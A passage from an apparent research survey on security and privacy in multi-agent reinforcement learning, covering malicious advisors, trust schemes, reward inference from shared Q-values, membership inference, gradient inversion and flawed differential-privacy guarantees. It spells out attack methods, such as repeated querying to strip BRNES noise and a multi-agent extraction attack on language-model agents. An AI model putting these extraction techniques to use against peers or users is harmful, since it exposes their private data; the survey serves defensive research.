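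The BRNES experiments used three grid worlds. The small world is a 5 × 5 grid with five agents and one obstacle, the medium world is a 10 × 10 grid with ten agents and three obstacles, and the large world is a 30 × 30 grid with 20 agents and five obstacles. The obstacles move randomly at every step. An agent loses 1.5 points for hitting an obstacle and 0.5 for hitting the edge of the grid. An episode ends when all the agents have reached the goal or run out of steps.

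The main measure is the time to goal, which is the average learning time in seconds before the agents reach the goal. The comparison methods are AdhocTD, with its majority vote, and differential advising:

| World | Malicious agents | AdhocTD | Differential advising | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 91.3 | 699.7 | 552.4 |
| Small | 20% | 3,125.1 | 776.5 | 584.9 |
| Small | 40% | 4,170.2 | 970.1 | 754.2 |
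| Medium | 0% | 750.2 | 1,032.7 | 1,188.9 |
| Medium | 30% | 14,845.5 | 2,470.1 | 1,598.2 |
| Medium | 40% | 15,640.1 | 2,660.2 | 1,877.8 |
| Large | 0% | 45,487.5 | 71,479.4 | 61,693.8 |
| Large | 30% | 164,852.8 | 95,172.9 | 73,740.8 |
| Large | 40% | 245,425.7 | 146,295.7 | 103,787.3 |

BRNES was the fastest method in all six settings with malicious agents. The example highlighted in the abstract is the medium world with 40% malicious agents, where BRNES took 1,877.8 seconds, about an eighth of AdhocTD's 15,640.1 and 71% of differential advising's 2,660.2. In the large world, BRNES was only a little more than twice as fast as AdhocTD. BRNES also needed fewer episodes. With 30% malicious agents in the medium world, the Q-values settled in fewer than 200 episodes under BRNES, about 400 under differential advising and about 900 under AdhocTD.

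Without malicious agents, BRNES was slower than AdhocTD in every world, by a factor of six in the small one. In the medium world it was also slower than differential advising. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the privacy noise and the extra computation for the zone and the blending. The slow uptake of honest advice under blending may also have contributed.

Each method's slowdown under attack is more informative than its raw times. In the medium world, raising the share of malicious advisors from zero to 40% made AdhocTD 21 times slower, which is unsurprising because it always follows the vote. Differential advising became 2.6 times slower and BRNES 1.6 times. In the small world, differential advising took 39% longer under attack and BRNES 37% longer, so almost all of BRNES's advantage over differential advising there was present without an attack. The evidence for BRNES as a defence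 therefore comes mostly from the comparison with AdhocTD and from the two larger worlds.

The attack was also fairly easy for an averaging method to handle. If the attacker shuffles at random, as the description suggests, it promotes a different action each time. Over many rounds, every action in a state gets the same false value on average. This narrows the gaps between actions but doesn't reverse them, so blending can cope even with many liars. Liars that consistently promoted the same bad action in each state would be a much harder test, as the example with two liars in five shows. False data that are hard to recognise can still differ greatly in the damage they do. This weakens Hossain and colleagues' argument that their simple attack loses no generality because any optimal attack would also involve data that are hard to tell from honest data.

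They also did not test an attacker that adapts. An attacker that knew about the 100-visit threshold could lie only about states near the goal, which agents visit most often. One that knew w could work out how many rounds it needed.

The comparisons leave out the most useful baselines, a median and agents that learn alone. The median would need only a small change to the code. Without agents that learn alone, it is impossible to say whether sharing was still worthwhile with 40% liars. Hossain and colleagues don't test the zone and the blending separately or try other values of w, and they don't report how many times they repeated each run. They also don't explain how they applied an attack on Q-values to AdhocTD, whose advisors send actions.

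Every agent in these tests keeps its Q-values in a table. In a deep Q-network, an update also shifts the estimates for similar states, so one false Q-value could affect the estimates for states that no agent had asked about.

### Learned trust

Derstroff and colleagues did use deep networks. Their method, also called peer learning, is meant for organisations that each train an agent for the same task, such as autonomous driving, and want the agents to help each other. Every agent has its own copy of the environment. At each step it asks all its peers what they would do in its state, then chooses among their suggestions and its own. It picks agent j's suggestion with probability proportional to exp(v_j/τ), where v_j is its trust in agent j and τ is a temperature that can fall during training, so that the choice increasingly favours the most trusted agents.

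The advisee updates its trust after following a suggestion:

v_j ← (1 − α) v_j + α [ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, π(s)) ]

Here r is the reward the advisee received, s′ is the state it reached, and π is its own policy. The bracket compares the result of the advice with what the advisee expected from its own choice. Unlike a check on the immediate reward, this can catch the kind of lie that Cheng and Li studied. Suppose the exit of a maze is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the advisee is three steps away, where its best action is worth 8.1. Good advice takes it to a cell worth 9, and 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, so the advice was as good as its own choice. Bad advice takes it to a cell worth 7.29, so the bracket is about −1.5. The reward is 0 in both cases, but the advisee loses trust only in the advisor that gave the bad advice.

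The calculation depends on the advisee already having accurate Q-values. At the start of training they are close to zero everywhere, so good and bad advice get about the same score and the advisee doesn't notice a malicious advisor. The same weakness affects a simpler variant, in which the advisee rates each suggestion by its own Q-value for the suggested action. Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that an untrained advisee using this variant might reject an expert.

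In their third variant, all agents add their experience of each advisor to a common buffer and use the same trust values, so a newcomer can benefit from its peers' bad experiences. Their main experiments combine all three variants with equal weight. However, because every agent can write to the common buffer, it has the same weakness as a shared replay buffer. A malicious agent could report excellent results from following its own advice and terrible results from following an honest rival's. They didn't test this attack.

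In the security test, a group of DQN agents learned to find a random goal at the edge of a large room, while one adversary always advised the others to move away from it. The honest agents learned to ignore the adversary and still did better than an agent learning alone. The BRNES tests did not include this comparison with a lone agent.

Trust values helped little when all peers were honest. In a 21 × 21 room, agents that chose advice by trust averaged a reward of 72 during training, compared with 68 for agents that picked a suggestion at random and 46 for a lone agent. In a 27 × 27 room, random choice did better than trust, averaging 69 against 58. The benefit among honest peers therefore came from having several suggestions, and trust is worth using mainly when a peer might be lying.

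A single adversary that always lies is among the easiest to catch. An adaptive liar could give good advice until the others trusted it, then lie only where it mattered. Derstroff and colleagues set α, the rate at which trust changes, to 0.99. Taken literally, this means the latest piece of advice determines almost all of the advisor's trust value, so a liar could regain trust with one honest answer. With a lower rate, earlier advice would count for more, but the advisee would take longer to notice when a trusted peer turned malicious. Adaptive liars, colluding liars and groups of more than ten agents remain untested.

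In Lei's thesis, a graph neural network (a network that works on the connections between agents) learns a weight for each neighbour's advice. As in peer learning, the advisee sets the weights and doesn't rely on what advisors claim about themselves. This matters because a lying advisor can dominate in a system like CONS, where Ba and colleagues weight each advisor by the exponential of its "prestige", which is its confidence multiplied by the square root of its visit count. If four honest advisors each have 25 visits and a confidence of 0.5, each has a prestige of 2.5. A liar that claims 100 visits and complete confidence has a prestige of 10 and gets 99.8% of the total weight.

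Ba and colleagues assume well-intentioned advisors, so this isn't a failure by their own standards. The same applies to *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), whose algorithms can evaluate an advisor and stay robust when its advice is poor. The intended advisors include imperfect physical models of wildfire spread. Such a model may be badly wrong, but nobody designs its errors to do the most harm or adjusts them when the advisee starts to distrust it.

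### Comparing copies of the same message

A more recent method protects shared Q-values on their way between agents. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, consider a network of agents that each have private costs and want to minimise the group's average cost. An attacker can alter or block messages on up to F links in each round of communication. The agents respond as follows:

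1. Each agent sends its Q-value for the current state and action to its neighbours, labelled with its own number.
2. Each agent forwards the values it has received, after discarding any whose label appears more than once.
3. An agent accepts a value only if at least 3F + 1 identical copies with the same label have reached it.
4. It moves its own Q-value towards the accepted ones and updates it with its own cost.

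If the attacker controls one link, an agent needs four matching copies. The network must have enough overlapping connections to supply them, and the number of values each agent sends can grow with the square of its number of neighbours. Lee and Panagou prove that every agent's estimates then converge to the optimal values. Earlier methods, which discard the most extreme reports, generally guarantee only a result close to the optimum. One reason is that agent A may use agent B's value while B discards A's, and this one-sided exchange biases the result.

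The proof assumes that all agents are honest and that only the links are under attack. A malicious advisor could send the same false value to all its neighbours, who would forward it unchanged, so every copy would match. Lee and Panagou accept this limit because finding the exact optimum is generally impossible when agents may lie. Since costs are private, a false Q-value can look exactly like an honest one from an agent with unusual costs.

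## What a peer can infer from shared Q-values and experience

An agent that shares honestly can reveal private information, and how easily a curious peer can extract it depends on what the agent shares. The peer can read the information directly from transitions but must infer it from Q-values. An observer who sees only behaviour or gradients has to reconstruct it, usually by testing many guesses.

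### Raw transitions

A shared transition lists the sender's state, action, reward and next state, so a receiver can learn all four without an attack. A robot that uses SUPER and shares a tenth of its steps reveals about 50 of its positions to its peers in a 500-step episode. When one transition ends in the state where another begins, the two were probably consecutive, so a peer can join them to reconstruct parts of the robot's route.

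The transitions SUPER selects probably reveal more than a random tenth would, because large TD errors tend to come from collisions, unexpected rewards and places that are new to the robot. Digital signatures would also tie each position to a particular robot. In medicine, the state itself can be confidential. Lei and colleagues give the example of systems that learn drug doses, which need patients' live health data and often transmit it unencrypted.

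### From Q-values to rewards

An answer that contains the Q-values of every action in a state shows which action the advisor prefers and by how much. In the BRNES experiments, agents moved at random 8% of the time, and a quarter of those moves would match the preferred action by chance. Someone who knew an agent's position and its Q-values there could therefore predict its next move 94% of the time.

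Working out a reward takes one more step. Once an agent has finished learning in an environment without randomness, its TD errors are zero, so every Q-value satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Anyone who knows the Q-values and γ can rearrange this to get the reward:

r = Q(s, a) − γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Suppose γ is 0.8, the action has a Q-value of 7.5 and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 10. The reward is then 7.5 − 0.8 × 10 = −0.5.

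These numbers fit the BRNES grid worlds, where the reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for hitting the edge of the grid. In a cell between the goal and the edge, the best action has a Q-value of 10. If a robot that hits the edge stays in the same cell, the action that hits the edge has a Q-value of −0.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 7.5. A single answer would contain both Q-values, so one request would be enough to reveal the penalty.

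*Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces* warned of this leak in 2019. It describes the reward function as the most vulnerable and valuable information a learner has to protect, because it summarises the task. For example, a competitor could learn from a delivery company's rewards how much battery wear the company will accept to save a minute.

But the calculation is easy to get wrong. The table shows the reward the attacker would infer in the same example after various mistakes. The true reward is −0.5 in every case.

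| Situation | Calculation | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 7.5 − 0.8 × 10 | −0.5 |
| The attacker assumes that γ is 0.9 | 7.5 − 0.9 × 10 | −1.5 |
| The advisor is still learning, and its Q-value has reached only 6 | 6 − 0.8 × 10 | −2.0 |
| The attacker picks the wrong next state, whose best action is worth 8 | 7.5 − 0.8 × 8 | 1.1 |
| The robot slips into a cell worth 5 one time in five, which lowers the Q-value to 6.7, and the attacker ignores this | 6.7 − 0.8 × 10 | −1.3 |

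Assuming the wrong γ would be especially misleading in BRNES, where −1.5 is the penalty for hitting an obstacle.

Until learning is finished, the error in the inferred reward is the same size as the advisor's TD error, which is 1.5 in the third row. Inferred rewards therefore become more accurate as agents learn, so an attacker gains by waiting. In a team, they may never become exact, because each agent's Q-values keep shifting as its teammates change their behaviour. Q-values for rarely tried actions also stay inaccurate for longer.

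Randomness makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards and policies in language models, gives the general formula, which replaces the best next value with its average over all possible next states. To use it, the attacker needs the probability of each next state, which a peer acting in the same environment can estimate from its own experience. If the reward is random, the formula gives only the average reward.

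Identifying the next state is easy on a known grid but much harder when each state is a camera image. What an attacker can infer also depends on the sharing method. PSAF's answers contain only the Q-value of the advisor's best action, so an attacker could work out the rewards along the advisor's preferred route but not the penalties it avoids.

However, PSAF leaks information about the advisor's updates through the confidence count in each answer. This count is a scaled-down number of updates, so a count of 15 means that the advisor has updated that action more than 15 times. An attacker that collected these counts across the grid could roughly map where the advisor had spent its time.

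### Asking until the table is complete

The curious advisee in the BRNES threat model copies the advisor's Q-table by asking about every state in turn, then uses the copy to infer the advisor's position, next actions and strategy. If a state consists only of the agent's position, a 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 400 Q-values, which the advisee could collect in 100 answers. BRNES gives each advisor a budget of 10,000 answers, enough to copy such a table 100 times.

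The rules that limit honest advisees would do little to stop this. An advisee's own program calculates whether to ask and how much of its asking budget remains, so a dishonest advisee can ignore both. Advisors answer only less experienced advisees, but each advisee presumably reports its own visit count, so a dishonest one could claim zero.

Hossain and colleagues measured how accurately and quickly an attacker could infer an advisor's movements by repeatedly querying it. Without added noise, the attack's success rate reached roughly 70% or more within 3,000 episodes. This is direct evidence that shared Q-values can leak information, but the paper doesn't define success, explain how the attacker turned Q-values into movements or give a success rate for guessing.

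Without those details, the 70% is hard to interpret. If the attacker had to find the advisor's exact cell on a 10 × 10 grid, 70% would be remarkable. If it had to predict which of four moves came next, a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and guessing a move towards the goal would do much better. Hossain and colleagues' attacker knew where the goal was, so some of its success might have had nothing to do with the Q-values. The attacker also knew the reward function, so the experiment didn't test whether it could recover rewards.

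The attack was also slower than learning. BRNES agents' Q-values settled in fewer than 200 episodes even when 30% of agents were malicious, so an attacker that needs thousands of episodes may mainly threaten agents that keep sharing long after they have learned the task.

An attacker can also learn from whether an advisor answers. It could claim 50 visits to a cell, then 100, then 200, and estimate how often the advisor has been there from when the answers stop. In the BRNES world with ten agents, the advisee's neighbour zone covers at most 49 of the 100 cells, so any reply rules out at least half of the advisor's possible positions. A second reply after the attacker has moved would rule out more. Adding noise to the Q-values would not prevent either attack. Nobody appears to have tested either one.

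An advisor could look for suspicious patterns, such as requests that jump from one side of the grid to the other when an honest robot can move only one cell at a time. But an attacker could ask about the cells in an order that a robot could walk, which can cover all 100 cells in 99 moves. The attacker could also spread its requests among several advisors, whose answers would probably be similar enough to combine if they had learned the same task.

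*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a related problem in language-model agents. An adversary questions several agents, each holding harmless fragments of information, and combines their answers into a private fact. Defenders that discussed risky questions together balanced blocking the adversary with helping honest users better than defenders that judged each question alone. Advisors that share Q-values could similarly compare their request logs, although the agents in the experiment were answering questions, not learning from each other.

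### Inference from behaviour alone

Three studies tested how much an attacker who never sees a Q-value can learn from an agent's policy or recorded behaviour, and each recovered a different kind of information. The agents in all three had learned alone, so the studies show what a trained agent can leak but not how much a team that shares Q-values or experience would leak.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, tried to recover the layout of a building from a robot trained to navigate it. They had noticed that a trained agent kept following its old route around obstacles after they had removed the obstacles, so the policy still contained traces of the original map. Their attacker could ask what the robot would do in any state, but it couldn't see inside the network. It knew the rewards, the position of the goal and some general rules about floor plans, such as that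 walls are one cell thick. The attack worked as follows:

1. Generate many random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. Work out the best policy for each plan and count how often it agrees with the robot's policy.
3. Keep the best-scoring plans and create new ones by combining pairs of plans and flipping a few cells between wall and free space.
4. Repeat, then choose the plan with the highest score.

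Pan and colleagues tested this on 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells. The attack identified 95.83% of cells correctly (all but about two of the 49) against robots trained with a policy-gradient method, which gives a probability for every action. It identified 89.55% (all but about five) against DQN robots, for which the attacker saw only the chosen action. Random search reached 69% and 61%, so the attack improved on it by about 27 and 29 percentage points.

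Pan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of robot to the extra information in the action probabilities. Methods that share the Q-values of all actions likewise give much more detail than methods that recommend a single action, so they may reveal more about the environment.

In a second test, the attacker had to pick the right training condition from a list. It trained its own policies under each condition, recorded how well they performed under all the others, and used the results to train a classifier to identify the training condition. The classifier identified the right one of six robot designs 81% to 82% of the time, and the right one of five levels of road friction 94% of the time. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that work well in many environments would be harder to attack, because they depend less on any one environment.

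An attacker that knows the environment can try to infer the rewards instead. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so their method chose one that made the agent's policy better than the alternatives by a large margin while keeping the rewards small overall.

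Prakash and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rewards behind policies trained by eight algorithms with built-in differential privacy. They used 24 maps of a frozen lake, half of them 5 × 5 and half 10 × 10, and nine privacy budgets, including one with no privacy, and repeated each test ten times. They found that the distance between the true and reconstructed rewards did not depend on the budget, and conclude that a private policy doesn't necessarily protect the rewards behind it.

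Another, less alarming explanation of their result is that the reconstructions were rough at every noise level. The noise in the deep-learning methods had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the loosest budget that still added noise and 94,229 at the strictest. A policy trained with that much noise should contain very little information about the rewards, so an accurate attack should have done worse against it than against a policy trained without noise. In the published examples, the attack found a wall and some rewarding blocks, but it also marked dead ends as rewarding and misjudged the middle of one map.

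In the later paper *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024), an observer again recovered rewards from a policy designed to hide them, this time using how often the agent took each action in each state. The paper instead proposes a policy that deliberately misleads the observer, which protected the rewards better than the noise-based method in its comparison.

Q-values still reveal more about rewards than behaviour does. If an agent's Q-values for two actions in a state change from 10 and 7.5 to 5 and 2.5, it prefers the same action by the same margin, but the implied rewards are different. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a method that fits only an agent's behaviour can't identify a single reward function without an extra assumption, such as a fixed reward for a reference action. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, under a fixed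 policy, each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function in a version of Q-learning that favours some randomness in the agent's choices.

A membership inference attack tests whether a given record was in an agent's training data. A company might use one to check whether a competitor had trained on its robots' rollouts, and a thief might use one to learn whose data an agent was trained on. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents trained on stored rollouts of simulated walking robots. The attacker saw only the rollouts that the target agent produced after training. It first trained similar agents on its own stored rollouts, so it knew which ones each agent had used. It then paired stored rollouts with new rollouts that these agents produced from the same starting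 state, kept only the actions, and trained a classifier to recognise pairs in which the agent had been trained on the stored rollout.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy for single rollouts and for batches of 50. A random guess would be right about half the time.

| Robot | Single rollout, 10 steps | Single rollout, longest tested | Batch of 50, longest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67% | 84% | 97% |
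| HalfCheetah | 55% | 81% | 96% |
| Ant | 62% | 79% | 98% |

The longest rollouts were 500 steps for Hopper and 200 for the others. Agents trained on longer rollouts also performed better, and Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that a better policy has a more predictable relationship to its training data. Training that improves performance may therefore reduce privacy somewhat.

The attack worked even though the agents trained on shuffled transitions from a replay buffer. Its accuracy fell considerably when Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the classifier on shuffled actions, so the policy evidently retained information about the order of actions in the original rollouts. Shuffling a replay buffer therefore isn't a privacy measure. A peer in a sharing team would be well placed to use this attack, because it trains on the same task and can produce its own examples.

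Researchers have since extended membership inference to newer systems. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots controlled by models that combine images, language and actions. It finds that both the models' internal signals and the robots' visible actions can reveal whether particular data was used in training. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test whether a language model was trained on a particular prompt. Because the model generates its own answers during this kind of training, the auditor has no fixed answer to look for. Their method instead compares how often the model solves the prompt before and after training, and measures how much its answers have changed.

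The method ranks a prompt used in training above an unused one about 80% of the time. It works less well if the model could already solve the prompt, because training then changes little. It requires the model's weights and its earlier version, or a close equivalent of that version. A node in a swarm such as SAPO receives only text from its peers, so it couldn't apply the method directly to a peer that kept its model private.

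### Gradients

In federated reinforcement learning, agents send gradients to a central server instead of their transitions, which is meant to protect privacy. The server combines the gradients, updates a common network and sends it back to the agents. A gradient specifies how to change each parameter of a network to reduce its error on the training data, and an attacker can sometimes use it to reconstruct the transition that produced it.

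*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes its attack as the first of this kind on federated reinforcement learning. The attacker has a copy of the network and starts with a random fake transition. It calculates the gradient that this transition would produce, compares it with the real one, and repeatedly adjusts the fake transition until the two gradients nearly match.

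Different transitions can produce the same gradient, so matching the gradient isn't enough to recover the transition. With γ = 0.8, a reward of −0.5 and a next state worth 10 imply a value of 7.5, but so do a reward of 3.5 and a next state worth 5. He and Anle reduce this ambiguity by penalising states that are far from typical ones, rewards outside the known range, and next states that differ from the predictions of a model of the environment. To estimate what is typical and build the model, the attacker needs a sample of real data equal to 0.3% of the training set.

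He and Anle tested the attack on federations of three agents and a server. In three simulated robot tasks, it recovered 79% to 84% of actions when the gradients contained a tiny amount of noise. More noise stopped the attack but also ruined learning. In Hopper, for example, noise that cut action recovery from 81% to 10% also lowered the agents' score from 95.5 to 35.

Larger batches weaken the attack because an agent usually averages its gradient over several transitions, which makes them harder to separate. In the Atari game Pong, the attack often produced only visual noise when a batch contained more than three transitions. It worked better in Hopper, where each state is a short list of numbers, but the error for a batch of ten was about 250 times the error for a single transition. These batches are smaller than normal. The DQN baseline in Schaul and colleagues' Atari experiments used 32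 transitions per update, so the attack may be much weaker against ordinary training than in its best results.

The attacker also has to read one agent's gradient before the server combines it with the others. A dishonest server or someone who intercepted an unencrypted upload could do this, but an ordinary peer receives only the updated network. A peer could calculate the combined gradient from two successive versions of the network and subtract its own contribution. If the federation had only two agents, the remainder would be the other agent's gradient, but in a larger federation it would be a mixture of several agents' gradients, which should be at least as hard to separate as a large batch.

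The newest work goes beyond single transitions. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TRACE, an attack that reconstructs sequences of a robot's private camera images from its gradients. It targets PPO and A2C, a related actor-critic algorithm. A reconstructed sequence could expose a robot's route through a home as well as individual rooms.

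*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, lists shared value networks alongside shared gradients as something from which every agent's training data might be recovered. A DQN shared between agents would be such a network. An agent that received it could calculate Q-values for any state without querying the sender, so limiting the number of queries the sender answers would not protect it.

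Language-model agents can also leak private inputs when they exchange internal representations instead of text. *LCGuard* (2026) considers an attacker that tries to reconstruct an agent's sensitive input from these representations, even if the agent never mentions that input in its output. The leak happens while the agents are working, whether or not they learn from each other.

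## Adding noise to shared Q-values

An advisor can protect its Q-values by changing them at random before it sends them. BRNES does this with local differential privacy, which limits how much any one answer can reveal. However, the guarantee in the BRNES paper doesn't hold as stated, because every noisy answer still consists of the advisor's real Q-values.

### What differential privacy guarantees

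Ordinary differential privacy relies on a trusted curator, who holds everyone's records and adds noise to each answer. The local form needs no curator, because each participant adds the noise before sharing anything. This suits advising, where the agent that receives the answer may be the attacker. A randomized procedure M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) = y]

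for every pair of possible inputs x and x′ and every possible output y. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely under one true value as under another. A peer that initially thought two values equally likely could be at most 73% sure of the right one after seeing the answer. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52%, and at ε = 10 it is 99.995%, which is hardly any protection.

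Privacy budgets add up when an agent answers repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues explain in their survey that m answers, each satisfying ε-differential privacy, together satisfy only mε-differential privacy, a rule called sequential composition. Ten answers at ε = 1 therefore have a combined budget of 10. If the answers draw on separate parts of the data, parallel composition applies instead, and the combined budget is just the largest individual budget.

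Whether the exception applies to a Q-table depends on what the advisor wants to hide. If it wants to hide the Q-values in one cell, answers about other cells don't use them directly. But bootstrapping spreads a reward's influence to many cells, so if the advisor wants to hide a reward, answers about all of those cells count against the same budget.

### Randomized response in BRNES

BRNES uses randomized response, a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. A respondent gives the true answer with a known probability and otherwise a random one, so nobody can be sure that a particular answer is true. With d possible answers and a budget of ε′, the probability of keeping the true one is

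p = e^ε′ / (d + e^ε′ − 1)

and each of the others has a probability of q = 1 / (d + e^ε′ − 1). The ratio p/q is exactly e^ε′, as the definition requires.

A BRNES advisor sends four Q-values, one for each direction, and divides its budget ε equally among them. At ε = 1, each value has a budget of 0.25. The advisor then keeps the value with a probability of about 0.30, or replaces it with one of its other three Q-values for the same state, each of which has a probability of about 0.23 of being chosen. It draws fresh noise for every request.

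This is a lot of noise. Suppose the true Q-values are 6, 3, 2 and 1. Over many answers, the advisor's reports for the four actions would average 3.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.9. The gap between any two actions shrinks to p − q, or 6.6%, of its true size. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets:

| Total budget ε | Chance of keeping a value | Chance of each replacement | Share of the gap that remains |
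|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 25.5% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 23.3% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 80.2% | 6.6% | 74% |

At ε = 1, an honest answer therefore ranks the actions almost at random. The advisee learns roughly how good the state is on average but very little about which action to take. It could restore the gaps between actions by dividing them by 0.066, but this would also multiply the random errors by 15. BRNES blends the noisy averages directly into the advisee's table without this correction.

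### Testing the guarantee

Hossain and colleagues prove that randomized response satisfies the definition for each value, then use composition to add the four budgets of ε/4. The proof requires a fixed list of possible outputs that is the same for every advisor, but in their algorithm the list is the advisor's own four Q-values.

For example, one advisor might have the values 6, 3, 2 and 1, and another 6, 3, 2 and 1.5. An answer containing a 1 has a positive probability of coming from the first advisor and zero probability of coming from the second, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality. The proof does work if the only secret is how a known set of four values is assigned to the four actions.

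The following calculations are an analysis of the published algorithm, not experimental results. They assume that the advisor's Q-values have stopped changing.

A curious advisee can learn the set from a few answers. At ε = 1, the chance that a given Q-value is missing from an answer is about 32%, so after five answers the advisee has about a 99% chance of having seen all four values. A stricter budget wouldn't help, because the chance of missing a given value would still be about 32% even if the advisor chose every reported value uniformly at random from its own set.

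The set may also reveal the assignment that the noise is supposed to hide. Its largest value is the value of the advisor's best action, and an attacker has a 99% chance of seeing that value within four answers for a state. If a state consists only of a position and ordinary moves earn nothing, the advisor's best move usually leads to the neighbouring cell whose largest value is highest. An attacker could therefore work out the advisor's preferred route across a 10 × 10 grid from about 400 answers by comparing neighbouring cells. The moving obstacles and the bonus cell would cause some mistakes, but lowering ε would not cause any more.

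An attacker can also defeat the noise by asking about one state many times and counting how often each value appears for a given action. The true value should appear in 30% of answers (p) and each of the others in 23% (q). After n answers, the true value's expected lead over one particular other value is n(p − q), with a standard error equal to the square root of n[p + q − (p − q)²]. The expected lead reaches two standard errors at n = 481, so about 500 queries separate the two values. By then the total budget has grown from 1 to about 500, and the formal guarantee has no practical meaning.

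An advisor's budget of 10,000 answers is enough to repeat the attack on about 20 states. While the advisor is still learning, its values change between answers, which makes the counts harder to interpret.

Both problems have possible remedies. An advisor could store its noisy answer for each state and repeat it until its Q-values changed. Asking again would then reveal nothing new, but an unlucky answer would mislead the advisee every time. To hide the set, all advisors could round their Q-values to the same public list, such as the 21 values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. With a budget of 0.25 per value, an advisor would keep the true entry only 6.0% of the time and choose each of the others 4.7% of the time. The guarantee would then hold for one answer, but only 1.3% of the gap between two actions would remain.

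### The measured trade-off

Without noise, the query attack on BRNES described earlier succeeded roughly 70% of the time or more. Hossain and colleagues report that success fell significantly as they increased the noise by lowering ε, and was lowest at ε = 0.1. This is evidence that noise protects against the attack they ran, but if their attacker treated each noisy answer as true, an attacker that compared sets or counted repeated answers could do much better.

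Learning slowed as privacy increased. In the medium world with 30% malicious agents, Q-values settled sooner at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.01, and agents with larger privacy budgets reached the goal in fewer steps and earned more reward. By the calculation above, though, even ε = 1 removes more than 90% of the difference between actions.

Without malicious agents, BRNES needed only slightly more steps than AdhocTD in the medium world, though it took more time. The privacy noise may have done little harm, or the advice may have contributed little even without the noise. The second explanation is plausible because BRNES agents ask for advice late and give it little weight.

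### Laplace noise within limits

Adding a random number to each Q-value avoids exposing the set. The usual choice is Laplace noise, which is mostly small but occasionally large. Its scale b is the average size of the noise, and the standard rule is

b = Δ/ε

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the largest difference that the noise has to hide. If two possible values can differ by 10 and ε is 1, the noise averages 10 in size.

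Laplace noise has no upper or lower limit, so it can push a Q-value outside its possible range. An agent can replace an out-of-range result with the nearest permitted value, which preserves the differential privacy guarantee because it uses only the noisy value. The agent can also redraw the noise until the result falls within the range. *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (Holohan, Braghin and colleagues, 2018) shows that redrawing usually breaks the guarantee if the scale of the noise stays the same.

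The reason is that the number of discarded draws depends on the secret. If the true value is at the edge of the range, about half the draws fall outside and the agent throws them away, which roughly doubles the probability of every remaining result. A value in the middle of a wide range loses few draws. The two cases now differ by more than the noise was designed to hide. For a range from l to u, Holohan and colleagues show that the scale must satisfy

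b ≥ Δ / [ε − log(C(l + Δ)/C(l))]

where C(x) is the probability that a draw centred on x falls within the range. Since b also affects C, a computer has to find the right scale by repeated approximation.

For a range from 0 to 10, a sensitivity of 1 and a target of ε = 1, the standard scale of 1 gives an actual budget of 1.49. Reaching the target requires a scale of about 1.61, or 61% more noise. When both the sensitivity and the target budget are small, the required noise approaches twice the standard amount. The standard scale is sufficient only if the sensitivity equals the whole range, because the two extreme values then lose equal shares of their draws.

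*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and La, 2023) adds bounded noise of this kind to shared Q-values, in a system built to test an attack. The paper sets the sensitivity equal to the whole range, u − l, which would make the standard scale correct, but its algorithm then multiplies the scale by the learning rate, 0.1. If the noise has to hide the difference between any two values in the range, as local differential privacy requires, it is ten times too small. By this calculation, the actual privacy budget is 10 per Q-value instead of 1, and an answer contains several Q-values.

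The learning rate would make sense if the secret were a single update, since one update can move a Q-value by only about a tenth of the range. But hiding one update protects much less than hiding the Q-value itself. The noise would also still be too small, because the standard scale for this case, worked out above, gives 1.49.

Correcting the scale would remove most of the information. Suppose Q-values range from −1.5 (the penalty for hitting an obstacle) to 10 (the reward for reaching the goal). With a budget of 1 for each value, an advisor whose true Q-value was 10 would report 5.2 on average, and one whose true Q-value was −1.5 would report 3.3. Fresh noise also averages out over repeated answers, as it does with randomized response.

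### Sharing only a sum

Cryptography can hide individual Q-values without distorting the result that agents need. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) applies this to VDN, which adds the agents' Q-values to get a team value. Ordinary VDN collects all agents' experience in one place for training, whereas in the paper's version, PE-VDN, each agent keeps its own experience and trains its own network.

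The agents still need to coordinate. For each training sample, agent i calculates

m_i = γ max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)

from its own observations. The team's TD error is the shared reward plus the sum of all the m_i. An agent needs this total to update its network, but it doesn't need to know anyone else's term.

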